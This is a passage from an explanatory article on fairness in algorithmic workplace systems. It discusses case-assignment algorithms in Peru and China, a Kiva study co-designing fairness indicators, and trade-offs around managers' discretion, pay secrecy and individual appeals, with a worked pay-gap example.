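Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, but the algorithm did not keep that pattern. It had little chance of doing so, because the agency ran it before hiring 34 of the 104 planned analysts. The agency was also using many temporary staff to clear a backlog, so the managers' knowledge was probably more useful than usual.

The Peruvian and Chinese results are compatible because Bai and colleagues kept the assignments the same and changed who seemed to make them, while the Peruvian agency changed the assignments themselves. Workers may welcome an impartial algorithm, but its impartiality won't help them much if it gives them the wrong work. An even caseload may also be unfair. A new analyst who gets as many difficult cases as an expert will look slow when the agency next rates performance.

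### Tracking both kinds of fairness

Neither surveys nor outcome tests are enough alone, so an employer needs to track both over time. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) developed such a set of indicators with nine employees of Kiva, a nonprofit through which individuals lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Kiva's software recommends loans to lenders, so it affects which borrowers get money.

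Indicators of distributive fairness include the risk to lenders compared with the benefit to borrowers, and how fair people think the results are. Kiva could also compare funding rates across regions and groups of borrowers. Indicators of procedural fairness include the share of lenders who follow recommendations instead of searching for themselves, and what users think of the software. Indicators of interactional fairness cover how photographs portray borrowers and how much information lenders receive.

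The employees defined fairness in different ways, and the researchers didn't ask them to agree on one definition. The researchers wanted indicators that different departments could discuss together, even if each cared about something different. One employee suggested rotating loans through the most visible positions, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by deciding for lenders which loans deserved attention.

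The study concerns lending, not employment. No borrowers or lenders took part, and the planned dashboard doesn't exist yet, so there is no evidence that the indicators make decisions fairer. The method is still easy to adapt. An employer could pair each figure from its records with a question to staff:

| Kind of fairness | From the records | From staff |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Adjusted pay gap, impact ratio, and hours received divided by hours wanted | Does your pay reflect your work? |
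| Procedural | Share of appeals that change a decision, and how long they take, for each group | Could you object, and did anyone consider it? |
| Interactional | Share of decisions that came with a specific reason | Was the reason clear, and did your manager treat you with respect? |

The two columns are most useful when they differ. If the records show a pay gap but staff are satisfied, staff may not know about the gap. If the records show no problem but staff are unhappy, the company may have chosen a standard they reject, or its data may leave out part of their work.

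### Design choices that trade one for the other

**Managers' discretion.** A fixed rule is more consistent, but a manager may know things that aren't in the data. In Peru, removing discretion made workloads more even but output worse. Keeping discretion allows favoritism, and managers can create a pay gap by overriding equal recommendations, as the earlier example showed. Ferreira and Cermeño León also found that a milder measure, suggesting completion dates, raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, mainly where managers still chose the cases. An employer could likewise let managers depart from a recommendation but require a reason, and test the final shares.

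**Pay secrecy.** Secrecy protects privacy and avoids arguments, but it makes errors hard to challenge. Openness can make people less satisfied with shares that haven't changed. In the snack experiment, people who had been happy with their own share lowered its rating from 6.50 to 5.89 after seeing everyone's, though some fall is likely in any group picked for its high ratings. Openness can also tempt managers to pay everyone the same to avoid defending differences, which would violate an equity standard. Publishing pay ranges, criteria and group gaps, but not individual salaries, avoids some of these problems.

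Individual appeals make it easier to correct a procedure's errors, but they help only the people who use them. Suppose an error underpays 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women by $1,000 each. Ten of the men and five of the women appeal, and the company corrects all their salaries. The average shortfall falls from $200 to $100 for men and from $200 to $150 for women, so the process has created a gap between the sexes even though it decided every appeal correctly. The company should keep the appeals, but whenever one succeeds, it should look for everyone else affected by the same error. In this example, it would correct the other 25 salaries without waiting for those employees to complain.
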